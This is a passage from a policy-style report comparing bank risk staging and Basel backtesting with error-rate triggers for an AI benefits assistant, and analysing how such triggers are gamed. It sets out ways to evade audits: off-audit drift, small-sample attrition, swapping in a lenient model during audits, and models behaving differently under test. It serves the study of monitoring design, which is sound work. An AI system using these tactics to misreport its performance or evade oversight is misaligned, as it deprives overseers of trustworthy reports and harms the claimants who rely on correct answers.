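The second parameter does the same job as the three-day window in the agency's rule. The researchers tested 27 combinations using data from January 2007 to November 2019 on home loans from a large South African bank, a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis. For each combination, they sampled about 250,000 monthly records, fitted a statistical model to 70% of them and checked its predictions on the rest.

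The table shows six of the combinations. Accuracy is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a record that met the definition than to one that didn't, so guessing would give 50%. The last column is the standard deviation, over time, of the share of loans that met the definition.

| Missed payments | Months in a row | Months ahead | Records meeting the definition | Accuracy | Variation over time (points) |
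| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6.2% | 91.3% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 6.1% | 86.5% | 1.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 36 | 5.2% | 79.0% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 4.7% | 88.0% | 1.54 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 3.8% | 88.9% | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0.6% | 84.6% | 0.26 |

Predictions three months ahead are the most accurate, but they change so often that loans move back and forth between the stages. These movements largely cancel out in the total, and the overall rate reacted weakly to the 2008 crisis. Predictions 36 months ahead are less accurate, and the overall rate is even steadier. The steadiest rates failed to follow the rising defaults of 2007 and 2008, so a steady warning rate doesn't show that a rule is good. Botha and colleagues consider nine months the best compromise.

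Counting only arrears that last two or three months makes the predictions more accurate, because it excludes borrowers who are late once and then catch up, but it also leaves fewer warnings and makes them less responsive to a crisis. Requiring two missed payments is much worse, because it removes about nine in ten cases. During the crisis, the share of loans that met this definition was below the default rate, even though stage 2 is meant to warn of default in advance. The result supports the 30-day presumption.

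The researchers then compared one of their best models (one missed payment, two months in a row, nine months ahead) with the ratio method. For a yes-or-no rule, accuracy is the average of the share of deteriorating loans it catches and the share of other loans it does not flag. Their model scored 76.8%. The ratio method scored 66.4% when any rise in default probability counted and 52.4%, barely above the 50% expected from chance, when the probability had to double.

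This is weaker evidence against the ratio method than it looks, because the default probabilities came from a basic model with seven inputs. That model left out the number of missed payments, which was the strongest predictor in all the researchers' own models. A bank with a better default model would probably get a better ratio. The two methods also predicted different things, since the ratio method had to predict arrears one month ahead. The new method still needs a cut-off, which Botha and colleagues set by assuming that a missed deterioration is six times as bad as a false warning, a figure they chose by judgement and experiment.

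### What European banks did with the choice

The European Banking Authority's *IFRS 9 Implementation by EU Institutions* (2023) examined 37 banks from 14 countries, which held about 74% of the assets of EU banking groups using these accounting standards. The figures are from December 2021 and cover loans to households and businesses. Several banks had kept more than 3% of their exposures (the amounts lent) in stage 1 even though their probability of default had at least tripled. An earlier exercise on lower-risk loans, using December 2020 data, found about 2%.

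The authority reads this as a sign that some banks move loans too late. Some of these cases are legitimate, because the low-risk exemption lets a bank ignore a rise from 0.1% to 0.4%. However, almost a third of the banks used the exemption for these loans, more than the authority thought appropriate, and they defined low risk very differently.

Some loans also went from stage 1 to stage 3 within a year, which suggests that stage 2 gave little or no warning. Depending on the bank and loan type, this typically happened to between 0% and 3% of stage 1 loans.

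Of the 37 banks, 25 assessed loans only one by one, which helps to explain the delays. IFRS 9 also provides for collective assessment, in which a bank moves a whole group of loans when it lacks information on individual borrowers. In a pandemic, for example, it could move all its hotel loans without waiting for each hotel's accounts.

The other practice, used by 13 of the banks, is to set the threshold at a percentile of past changes in default probability. Suppose a bank uses the 95th percentile of last year's changes. That might be a doubling after a calm year but a fivefold rise after a recession, in which case a borrower whose risk has quadrupled stays in stage 1. The threshold is therefore most lenient when the danger is greatest, and the bank moves about 5% of its loans either way.

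Most banks had methods for comparing their predictions with what later happened, but the European Banking Authority found that they seldom used the results to improve their models. Like the workshop participants NIST consulted about AI, these banks often lacked a link between a finding and an action.

Differences between banks are just as large in the United Kingdom. Forrest compares the share of loans that the largest UK banks had in stage 2 at the end of 2023 and concludes that the rules determine how many loans move there only to within a factor of about two. The shares varied far more than the banks' default rates did, though some of the variation must reflect real differences between their borrowers. He thinks the guidance leaves banks a wide choice that they can "interpret or game arbitrarily".

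He also warns that moving loans between stages can distort the figures for each stage, an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose a bank moves 100 loans from stage 1 to stage 2. They are the riskiest in stage 1, with six defaults, but safer than those already in stage 2:

| | Before the move | After the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 1 | 14 defaults in 900 loans (1.6%) | 8 in 800 (1.0%) |
| Stage 2 | 20 in 100 (20%) | 26 in 200 (13%) |
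| All loans | 34 in 1,000 (3.4%) | 34 in 1,000 (3.4%) |

The default rate has fallen in both stages, although the same borrowers default. An auditor who looks at each stage separately would see a false improvement. The same would be true of AI systems sorted into risk classes.

### The threefold backstop

To limit late transfers, the European Banking Authority expects banks to treat a threefold increase in default probability as the latest point at which a loan moves to stage 2. The €100,000 loan, which went from 5% to 15%, has reached it. Banks are supposed to act sooner in many cases, especially for loans that were risky from the start. (A loan with an initial default probability of 40% can never triple it.)

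In *How Regulatory Backstop Measures Can Lead to Worse Risk Management* (2023), Folpmers, a partner at the consultancy Deloitte, argues that the backstop moves sound loans to stage 2. In his example portfolio, each loan has a risk score and moves to stage 2 at a score of 125. This threshold produces 3.3% false acceptances (loans that stayed in stage 1 and defaulted) and 16.3% false rejections (loans that moved and never defaulted). The two rates would be equal at a threshold slightly above 150, so by his standard the bank is already too cautious. A backstop can only add loans to stage 2, which worsens the imbalance, raises provisions and takes up staff time. It also does not make the score better at separating good loans from bad.

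Folpmers is right that a backstop works in only one direction, but his argument treats a missed deterioration and a false warning as equally costly. If a missed deterioration costs six times as much, as Botha and colleagues assume, the best cut-off is lower than he suggests, and 125 may not be too cautious. He also counts every stage 2 loan that doesn't default as a mistake, but stage 2 is for loans that have become riskier, and most of those still get repaid. The €100,000 loan belongs in stage 2 with a default probability of 15%, and 85 of every 100 loans like it will never default.

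His objection is more convincing for very safe loans. A loan whose probability of default rises from 0.1% to 0.3% trips the backstop, though only three in 1,000 such borrowers will default. In *Some options for evaluating significant deterioration under IFRS 9*, Chawla, Forest and Aguais suggest combining a percentage increase with an absolute level of risk, which would keep such loans in stage 1. AI triggers have the same problem with rare errors. If an error goes from one answer in 100,000 to three, its rate has tripled, but whether that matters depends on the error's consequences.

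### The Basel traffic-light test

Banks also use models to estimate how much they could lose on their trading in a day. The Basel traffic-light test sorts these models by how well their estimates hold up against actual results. It is closer to an AI trigger than IFRS 9 is, because it follows one deployed model from day to day. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agree on common rules, set out the original version in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996).

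Each day the model estimates the bank's value at risk, the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If the estimate is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million, that day is an *exception*, as the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Key requirements* (2007) explains. A loss of €50 million would also count as one exception. The bank counts the exceptions over the previous 250 business days, about a year, and a sound model should have 2.5 on average.

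The count determines how much capital the bank needs, meaning funds from its owners that can absorb losses. The bank multiplies the model's measure of market risk by a factor that rises with the number of exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* contains the version in effect since January 2023:

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber (yellow in older texts) | 5 | 1.70 |
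| | 6 | 1.76 |
| | 7 | 1.83 |
| | 8 | 1.88 |
| | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

If the model measures the bank's market risk at €100 million, the bank needs €150 million of capital with four exceptions and €170 million with five, before other additions.

A sound model will sometimes have five exceptions by bad luck. If exceptions occur independently, the probability is:

P(5 or more) = 1 − Σ C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k), summed from k = 0 to k = 4, = 10.8%

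So about one sound model in nine is outside the green zone at any given time. The same formula gives the results for models that underestimate risk, so that exceptions happen two or three times as often as they should:

| True share of days with an exception | Green | Amber | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

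The Basel Committee chose three zones because no single limit on exceptions reliably separates sound models from inaccurate ones. The Saudi central bank's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones* gives the example of rejecting every model with seven or more exceptions. An inaccurate model, with exceptions on 3% of days, would still pass 37.5% of the time. Lowering the limit to five cuts this to 12.8%, but the test then rejects one sound model in nine.

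The limits of five and ten exceptions come from a statistical convention. According to *Backtesting exception KPI*, the yellow zone starts at the lowest count for which a sound model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many exceptions or fewer. The red zone starts at the lowest count for which that chance is at least 99.99%. A sound model has a 95.9% chance of five or fewer exceptions, so the yellow zone starts at five. Sound models fall in the yellow zone more than 5% of the time because five itself counts as yellow.

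The Basel Committee acknowledges that an accurate model can end up in amber, and it describes the multipliers as the "presumptive" response, which resembles the agency's rollback by default. By contrast, an accurate model gets a red result in only about one in 4,000 cases.

The test is slow because it gets only one observation a day. If a bank starts with no exceptions and its model then produces them on 3% of days, the bank takes an average of 167 business days, or about eight months, to reach five exceptions.

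The multipliers may also be too low to deter banks from using a model that understates risk. Suppose the true market risk is €100 million and daily results follow a bell curve. With a sound model, the multiplier averages 1.53, so the bank needs about €153 million of capital. A model with three times as many exceptions would measure the risk at about €81 million. Its multiplier averages 1.82, so the bank needs about €147 million. The worse model therefore reduces the bank's required capital by about 4%, unless supervisors impose a further penalty.

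### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison between these rules and AI triggers is based on how the rules are built, not on a trial of such stages with AI systems.

| | IFRS 9 | Basel test | Benefits assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad event | Default | Loss above the daily estimate | Answer that contradicts the benefit rules |
| Unit of risk | Money | Money | Share of answers |
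| Starting point | Risk when the bank made the loan | Exceptions on 1% of days | 2% wrong at launch |
| Outcome data | Every loan, after months or years | Every trading day, by the next day | 500 answers a day |
| Outside check | Auditors and supervisors | Supervisors | Whatever the contract provides |
| Price of a worse stage | Larger provision | More capital | None before the rollback |

Staging suits AI systems with checkable tasks much better than general chatbots, because nobody can count exceptions without first defining them. Banks largely agree on what a bad loan is. At 30 of the banks in the European sample, at least 93% of the loans that supervisors class as non-performing were in stage 3. The benefits assistant comes close to that level of agreement, because written rules determine which answers are wrong. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 doesn't, since OpenAI's testers could say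 only that the model felt slightly off.

The provision formula converts the risk of a mortgage and of a business loan into a common unit, euros, so a bank can add and compare them. The assistant's error rate counts every wrong answer equally, though one about opening hours may cost a claimant a bus fare and one about the savings limit several months of housing support. The agency could assign a cost to each kind of error, as in the earlier example with €20 per wrong answer. This gets much harder across different AI systems, as Anterola and colleagues found with biological weapons.

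A loan normally keeps the same borrower and much the same terms until it ends, but a developer may replace an AI model several times a year. If every update counted as a new system with a new baseline, a slow decline could go unnoticed, as it does when the agency compares each month only with the one before. The baseline therefore has to stay with the service rather than the version. Banks have trouble with old baselines too. Fourteen of the 37 banks in the European sample used 12-month default probabilities instead of lifetime ones, in some cases because they had no lifetime figures for older loans.

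The Basel test needs no historical baseline, because the model implies how often exceptions should occur. This part transfers well to AI, because a deployer could compare the error rate with the accuracy figure that the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to declare. However, a bank that exaggerates its risk to avoid exceptions must hold extra capital, while an AI developer that declares a poor accuracy figure to avoid alarms may lose nothing unless customers go elsewhere.

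A bank eventually learns whether each borrower paid. The agency often doesn't learn whether an answer was right, so it has to pay people to check a sample. But these checks give it far more data than the Basel test has. A daily limit of 20 errors detects a doubled error rate in about two days, whereas a bank's model with twice the proper number of exceptions still has a 44% chance of being in the green zone after a year.

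Forrest describes external auditors as the main judges of whether a bank's provisions comply with the accounting standard. A separate standard, IFRS 7, also requires banks to publish how they decide that a loan's risk has risen significantly. Developers of high-risk AI systems don't have to publish their monitoring plans. However, bank supervisors validate the models that determine capital but not the ones behind provisions, which the European Banking Authority gives as one reason for comparing banks with each other.

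Both finance rules attach a cost to each stage, but the increases differ greatly in size. At the threshold, the provision for the €100,000 loan increases fivefold, while the largest single step in the Basel table, from four exceptions to five, raises the multiplier by 13%. A bank thus has much more to gain from keeping one loan below the threshold than from hiding one exception. The benefits assistant's developer faces no charge for deterioration short of a rollback. If the error rate stays at 3.5% for a year, claimants bear the harm from the extra wrong answers, and the developer owes nothing unless the contract requires payment.

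## Ways to satisfy a trigger without keeping the system sound

The benefits assistant's developer can avoid a rollback by improving the assistant or by lowering the error rate that reviewers record. Many actions do both, so a definition of gaming has to separate the two effects.

### Gaming and improvement

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formalises the difference between gaming a decision rule and making a real improvement. In its example, a software company's screening program favours job applicants with open-source contributions. An applicant who learns this and writes more open-source code gets a better score. She has improved if the practice also makes her a better engineer than she would have been without the extra contributions. If skilled engineers merely tend to contribute more, and contributing teaches her nothing, she has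 gamed the program.

For a trigger, the same comparison gives an amount:

gamed part = fall in the recorded rate − fall in the true rate

Both drops are measured against what would have happened without the action. If the recorded error rate drops from 4% to 2% and the true rate from 4% to 3%, one point of the recorded drop is real and one point is gaming. Miller and colleagues instead classify a rule as encouraging improvement if the true outcome gets better on average, however slightly, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. Under their definition, a developer could claim a two-point improvement when the true rate fell by only a tenth of a point.

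The true rate depends on what the trigger is for. An assistant that sends every hard question to the local office has really improved if the agency only wants fewer wrong answers. But if the agency wants claimants to get the right help, it also has to count those who got no useful answer, and by that measure the assistant has become worse.

A trigger based on a symptom can still lead to improvement. Suppose it counts how many users ask the same question twice, which is a result of bad answers. If improving the answers is the easiest way to bring the count down, the developer will probably do that. If hiding the box for follow-up questions is easier, it may do that instead. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reward improvement is as hard as finding out which variables cause which. To judge a measure, an agency therefore has to know what the developer could do to change it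 and how hard each option would be.

### Honest choices and fraud

Reviewers have to decide whether a correct answer that leaves out a deadline counts as wrong. Suppose the error rate is 4.4% if such answers count as wrong and 3.1% if they don't. Both definitions are defensible, and the choice is honest if the agency makes it before seeing the results and applies it to the baseline too. If the agency switches to the laxer definition after a bad week and keeps the old baseline, the recorded rate falls by 1.3 points while claimants get the same answers.

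| | Recorded errors | Service to claimants | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement | Fall | Gets better | The developer corrects the savings limit |
| Honest choice | Depend on the definition | Stays the same | Before launch, the agency decides how to count incomplete answers |
| Gaming | Fall | Stays the same or gets worse | After a bad week, the agency stops counting incomplete answers |
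| Fraud | Fall on paper | Stays the same or gets worse | The developer finds 4% and reports 2% |

The distinction between gaming and fraud comes from accounting. In *Earnings Management*, Patricia Dechow and Douglas Skinner write that both involve an intent to distort a company's earnings, but only fraudulent accounting violates the accounting standards. AI monitoring has few written standards, so conduct that would be fraud in a bank's accounts may be only gaming in a monitoring report. A precise contract can supply the missing standard. If it states that an answer that omits the deadline is wrong, a developer that leaves such answers out of its error count is making a false report.

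Researchers on public management often treat gaming as deliberate. *Reactivity and the Dialectics of Performance Measurement* defines it as "reactive subversion", a phrase from Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's work on English health care. For monitoring, a definition that leaves out intent is more practical, because an auditor can compare the recorded rate with the true one but can't observe motives. Intent matters later, when somebody has to decide on a penalty. A useful test then is whether the agency would have changed its definition of what counts if the change had raised the recorded rate.

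### Three hard cases

**Retraining on the monitored cases only.** Suppose the agency replaces its daily sample with a fixed list of 500 test questions, covering only the kinds that make up 20% of what claimants ask. The developer trains the assistant on the list, and errors on those kinds of questions fall from 4% to 2%. Errors on all other questions stay at 4%, so the true overall rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.6%. The record shows a 2-point improvement, but the true rate improved by only 0.4 points, and the other 1.6 come from gaming.

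But good developers also retrain on failures. If the list shows that the assistant uses the old savings limit, correcting it improves the answers to thousands of questions that aren't on the list. An auditor can ask new questions to check whether retraining fixed the underlying problem or only the answers to the listed questions.

A longer list of audited cases helps, but only up to a point. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, study a company that must keep its model's decisions on the audited cases but may change all the others. Suppose the model approves 250 of 500 people in each of two groups. To approve everyone in one group and reject everyone in the other, the company would have to change 500 decisions. If the auditor has checked 200 of those 500, the company can still change 300, and the gap in approval rates can reach 300 ÷ 500 = 60 percentage points. This is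 a worst case, because the company knows which cases the auditor checked and can change any other decision. In experiments with ordinary models, the possible gap was smaller but did not disappear as the audit grew.

**Narrowing the permitted use.** Disability questions make up 20% of the traffic, and the assistant gets 12% of them wrong, against 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is 4%. Without disability questions, it is 2%. Whether that is gaming depends on what happens to the people who ask them:

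- If the assistant passes them to staff who answer correctly, claimants are better off, although the agency pays for the staff time.
- If the assistant turns them away, the record improves and a fifth of users get no help.
- If the terms of use exclude disability questions but the assistant keeps answering them, and reviewers skip those answers as out of scope, the true error rate is still 4%.

**Resetting the baseline after an update.** Suppose the agency's limit is 4%, double the baseline error rate of 2%. After an update, the error rate rises to 3.5%, and the developer asks the agency to treat the updated assistant as a new system, which would raise the limit to 7%. The request is fair if claimants' questions have become harder. In that case, a frozen copy of the launch version would also get about 3.5% of them wrong. If the copy still gets 2% wrong, the update has made the assistant worse,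 and a new baseline would hide the decline.

US weapons programmes once had the same loophole and could avoid reporting a cost overrun by adopting a new baseline estimate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, Congress closed it by adding a comparison with the original estimate, so programmes now have to report costs 15% above the current estimate or 30% above the original one.

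### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which goes back to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart.

The *regressional* form comes from noise. Suppose the developer builds ten candidate updates, each with a true error rate of 3%, tests each on 500 answers and ships the one with the fewest errors. By luck alone, that update will have about nine errors on average, or 1.9%. Nobody has cheated, but the rate will return to 3% when claimants use the update. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this form the easiest to handle, because a developer who knows how noisy the test is can discount the winner's score.

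Discounting works less well if the measure is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the error follows a bell curve, the Goodhart effect is weak. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the correlation between the measure and the goal turns negative among the top scores. For example, a fault in the reviewers' software might mark every answer as correct. An assistant with a true error rate of 2% would get 500 answers right in a day only about once in 24,000 days, so the agency should check the software first if it sees a perfect score.

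In the *extremal* form, the measure reaches values at which its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Among versions of the assistant with error rates between 2% and 5%, a lower rate probably means that more claimants get the right help. But a version with an error rate of 0.1% may have reached it by refusing to answer anything difficult. Extremal error is harder to foresee than regressional error because data from ordinary versions contain no sign of it.

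The *causal* form results from the agency's own intervention. Suppose reviewers notice that answers citing a paragraph of the benefit rules are rarely wrong, because the assistant cites one only when it has found the right rule. The agency starts to track citations as an easily measured proxy for accuracy, then instructs the assistant to cite a paragraph in every answer. Every answer now has a citation, so citations no longer indicate whether an answer is right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. If long answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, rewarding length produces longer answers of the same quality.

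The *adversarial* form involves another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include here the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. If the agency paid for every error the developer found and fixed, the developer would gain by leaving easy errors in each update. The developer could also game the reviews without deception, by assigning its best engineers to the topics that reviewers check and neglecting the rest. A model may also behave differently when somebody is testing it.

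Only the adversarial form requires a second party whose interests differ from the agency's. The regressional and extremal forms can arise whenever someone selects by an imperfect measure, and the causal form can arise from a well-meant intervention. An auditor who finds a gap between the recorded and true error rates therefore can't treat it as proof of bad faith.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one may not be what Goodhart meant. The first objection matters in practice. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that an adversary works by producing one of the other effects, so an agency can't tell from the label "adversarial" what to repair. A developer that deliberately ships the luckiest of ten updates causes the same regressional error as one that does so innocently, and the remedy in both cases is to test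 the chosen update again.

### A simulation of twelve reports

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports on its own system again and again to an auditor. They published the benchmark in May 2026 and revised it in July. Its 12 rounds represent six years of half-yearly reports, the rhythm that the EU's Digital Services Act sets for very large online platforms. Each round has three steps:

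1. The true value, a share for which higher is better, moves up or down at random by about two percentage points.
2. The company reports a value and the number of cases behind it, either 1,000 or 100.
3. The auditor either skips the round or audits it. In an audit, it learns the true value and applies a decision rule.

The auditor flags the report if

|reported − true| > tolerance + 1.96 × √(reported × (1 − reported) ÷ cases)

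The square root is the usual margin for sampling error, so a report based on fewer cases gets a wider margin. The tolerance is zero in the main experiments. The auditor commits to its policy first, then the company commits to a reporting strategy, and both stay fixed for the 12 rounds.

The company has five strategies besides honesty:

| Strategy | What the company reports |
| --- | --- |
| Delay | The true value from two rounds earlier |
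| Drift | The true value plus 5 points |
| Cherry-pick | The highest of five noisy estimates |
| Attrition | When the true value is below 40%, that value plus 5 points, based on 100 cases instead of 1,000 |
| Off-audit drift | The truth in rounds it expects the auditor to check, and 5 points more in the others |

Drift can represent a plain lie or one flattering definition that the company always uses, while cherry-picking represents a company that looks for a new definition each time.

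The auditor has five policies. With rounds numbered from 0 to 11, they are:

| Policy | Rounds audited |
| --- | --- |
| One-shot | Round 5 only |
| Periodic | Rounds 2, 5, 8 and 11 |
| Scheduled-random | Four rounds drawn at random and announced in advance |
| Sample-size floor | As periodic, and the auditor also flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases |
| Escalation | Rounds 4 and 8, and every later round once an audit finds a gap above 4 points |

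Two measures add up the misreporting:

W = Σ cases in the report × |reported − true|, over the rounds without an audit

C = Σ (1,000 − cases in the report) × |reported − true|, over all rounds

Under periodic audits, drift gives W = 8 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 400. W covers people the report includes, and C covers people the company left out. Burnat and Davidson don't add the two, and neither is an estimate of harm.

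The table shows the average round of first detection over 30 runs, with W in brackets. Runs without detection count as round 12. The true value starts at 50%, except in the attrition row, where it starts at 30%.

| Strategy | One-shot | Periodic | Scheduled-random | Floor | Escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | 10.1 (225) | 6.4 (163) | 7.2 (169) | 6.4 (163) | 8.7 (164) |
| Drift | 5.0 (550) | 2.0 (400) | 1.3 (400) | 2.0 (400) | 4.0 (200) |
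| Cherry-pick | 5.7 (507) | 2.7 (375) | 2.3 (379) | 2.7 (375) | 4.4 (236) |
| Attrition | never (54) | never (39) | never (40) | 2.0 (39) | never (20) |
| Off-audit drift | never (550) | never (400) | never (400) | never (400) | never (500) |

C is about 534 in every cell of the attrition row and zero in the others.

The auditor catches drift at its first audit under every policy. Catching it doesn't lower W, because a flag has no consequences in the simulation and the company keeps misreporting. Escalation halves W compared with periodic audits only because it leads to more audits.

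Under periodic audits, cherry-picking inflates the reports by 4.5 points on average, about as much as drift does, even though each of the five estimates might be defensible. Delay produces almost no average gap because the true value is as likely to rise as to fall. If a system were steadily getting worse, old figures would always make it look better than it is.

### What the floor, escalation and secrecy change

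Attrition escapes detection because the company controls the sample size. Around a reported value of 50%, the margin of error is 3.1 points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100, so a 5-point gap that would be suspicious in the larger sample is acceptable in the smaller one. The 500-case floor catches this at the first audit, but it would also flag every honest company with fewer cases to report. A flag should therefore lead to a request for more evidence before anyone draws conclusions about honesty.

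Escalation reacts to attrition without formally detecting it. After the first audit finds a gap above 4 points, the auditor checks every remaining round. It sees the same 5-point gap about eight times and accepts it each time because it judges each report separately. If it pooled the eight reports, it would have 800 cases and a margin of about 3.3 points at a reported value of 35%, which the 5-point gap would exceed. The benchmark doesn't include pooling, which, like the cumulative sum rule, uses evidence from earlier rounds.

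Neither remedy works against off-audit drift. The company tells the truth whenever the auditor looks, so the floor flags nothing and escalation never starts. Escalation, with a W of 500, does worse here than periodic audits because it begins with only two planned audits.

In a separate experiment, Burnat and Davidson kept the randomly drawn schedule private but left the measure and the decision rule public. In all 30 runs, the auditor caught a company that always added 5 points, at round 1.3 on average. Another company guessed which four rounds would be audited and reported honestly in those. The auditor caught it in every run too, at round 2.1 on average, and W fell to 257. To escape, the company would have to guess all four rounds correctly, and there are 495 possible combinations.

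Honest companies also get flagged. When Burnat and Davidson added ordinary sampling error to truthful reports, about 5% of audits produced a false alarm, and between 16.5% and 19.5% of honest companies had at least one false alarm over four audits. A Bonferroni correction reduced that share to 6.5% or less, but under periodic audits it delayed the detection of cherry-picking from round 2.7 to round 4.2. A regulator might grant a tolerance of 5 points to avoid disputes over false alarms, but this would let both drift and attrition go undetected under every policy that relies on the decision rule and a fixed schedule.

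### The lemma on the benefits assistant

Burnat and Davidson summarise the two ways a company can escape detection in a lemma. The company can misreport in any round the auditor skips or, if the auditor checks every round, misreport with small samples. The lemma applies when the auditor fixes its schedule in advance and relies only on the decision rule, and when the gap exceeds the margin for the larger sample but fits within the margin for the smaller one.

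Suppose the benefits assistant's developer measures the error rate itself and sends the agency a monthly report. The true rate is 4%, the developer reports 2%, and the tolerance is zero. The gap is 2 points, and the margin depends on the number of answers behind the report:

- 1,000 answers: 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000) = 0.87 points, so the agency flags the report
- 100 answers: 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100) = 2.74 points, so it accepts the report

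The developer avoids being flagged with any sample of up to 188 answers. Requiring at least 500 answers reduces the margin to 1.2 points and prevents this, though a smaller lie could still go undetected. If the true rate were 3%, the agency could flag the lie only if the report was based on at least 753 answers.

When the report covers 1,000 answers in an unaudited month, the 2-point gap corresponds to 20 wrong answers missing from the report, all counted in W. If the report covers only 100 answers, the same 20 errors are missing, but W falls to 2 and C is 18 because most of the errors are now among answers the report never covered.

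The calculation assumes, as the benchmark does, that an audit reveals the exact true rate. In practice, the agency would have to check its own sample, and the margin would have to cover sampling error in both that sample and the developer's. If the agency checked 500 answers, the margin would grow from 0.87 to about 1.9 points, even if the developer's report were based on 1,000 answers. The agency would then miss the 2-point gap nearly half the time.

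Other simplifications limit what the benchmark can show. Its data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose values that would activate each strategy. For example, attrition with a 5-point gap would fail if the minimum were 500 cases instead of 100. Off-audit drift has a zero gap in audited rounds by definition. Nobody in the simulation gains or loses anything, so it has no equilibrium and cannot show which strategy a rational company would choose. It also contains no evidence of how often real companies use these strategies. The benchmark is useful mainly for checking a planned rule against specific tricks.

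### What developers and deployers can each do

A developer controls the model, the updates and often the logs. A deployer controls who uses the system, which answers reviewers see and how complaints reach it. Their opportunities differ accordingly:

| Part of the monitoring | Developer | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Make the assistant turn hard questions away | Tell reviewers to count only serious mistakes |
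| Sample | Train on test questions it knows in advance | Draw more answers from easy topics |
| Baseline | Present each update as a new system | Measure the baseline in an unusually bad month |
| Window | Release a risky update just after an audit | Skip the reviews in a difficult week |
| Other evidence | Limit access to the logs | Send complaints to an office that doesn't count them |

A developer can also show the auditor a different system from the one it normally runs. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a platform that uses a more lenient moderation model during an audit and returns to the old one afterwards. The agency's daily sample is partly protected against this because it consists of answers that real claimants have already received.

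The developer's incentives depend partly on the deployer. Burnat and Davidson (2026) model this relationship mathematically in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. In their model, the developer decides how open its system is to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and a regulator imposes penalties if there is evidence of harm. Being more open than customers require costs the developer money and makes penalties more likely, so the developer is only as open as they require.

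The deployer monitors because evidence helps it to get compensation or change supplier. If changing supplier is very expensive, the evidence is worth less and the deployer monitors less. The expected penalty falls, and so does the developer's spending on safety. Burnat and Davidson call the result *proxy compliance*: the developer meets every visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society. They give an example in which the probability of harm is 60% if the developer does nothing:

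| Situation | Probability of harm |
| --- | --- |
| High switching costs, no independent audit | 37% |
| Low switching costs, no independent audit | 27% |
| Low switching costs and a strong independent audit | 0% |

These figures use invented parameters to illustrate the mechanism and don't predict the size of any effect. The model has only one developer and leaves out reputation. Its ordering is still plausible for the benefits agency, where a service manager has little to gain from proving that the assistant is getting worse if replacing it would take two years. Penalties for harm itself also make the developer in the model spend more on safety, and that direct incentive doesn't depend on how much it lets others inspect.

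Deployers have reasons to keep a trigger from firing. An agency may have promised savings from the assistant, or it may lack the staff to replace it for a week. If the agency also takes the sample, marks the answers and reports the result, nobody else is in a position to notice gaming. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* calls gaming an "inevitable consequence" of a hospital target that had no independent verification.

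A deployer can also game a trigger to set off alarms. If the contract makes the developer pay the agency €10,000 for each alarm, the agency profits from a higher recorded error rate. If 12% of disability answers and 2% of other answers are wrong, the agency could produce any rate between 2% and 12% by choosing which topics to sample.

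## Evidence that known criteria change behaviour

The tricks described so far come from invented examples and a simulation. To show that real organisations use them, a researcher needs the reported figure, the true figure, and variation in how much the organisation gains by misreporting. Banks provide all three, because they report their risk in advance and their actual losses can be compared with it later. Developers of AI systems publish far less, so there is less evidence about them.

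### Trading risk when capital is short

A bank that underestimates its trading risk needs less capital today. The Basel test penalises a bank for too many exceptions, which are days on which it loses more than its own estimate, but the penalty comes months later, if at all. Underestimating risk is most attractive to a bank that is short of capital. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether such banks have more exceptions.

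The data are 497 quarterly observations from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. The big advantage of using exceptions is that a bank doesn't get more of them just by taking more risk; it has to underestimate that risk. A sound model produces exceptions on 1% of days whether the bank trades cautiously or recklessly.

| Period | Average exceptions per quarter |
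| --- | --- |
| Expected from a sound model | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| All years | 0.54 |

The average over all years looks acceptable, but at the 2007–2009 rate a bank would have six exceptions a year, enough to put it in the amber zone. The financial crisis would have caused many of these exceptions at honest banks too, since markets moved more than their models predicted. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity (its owners' funds as a share of its assets) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter.

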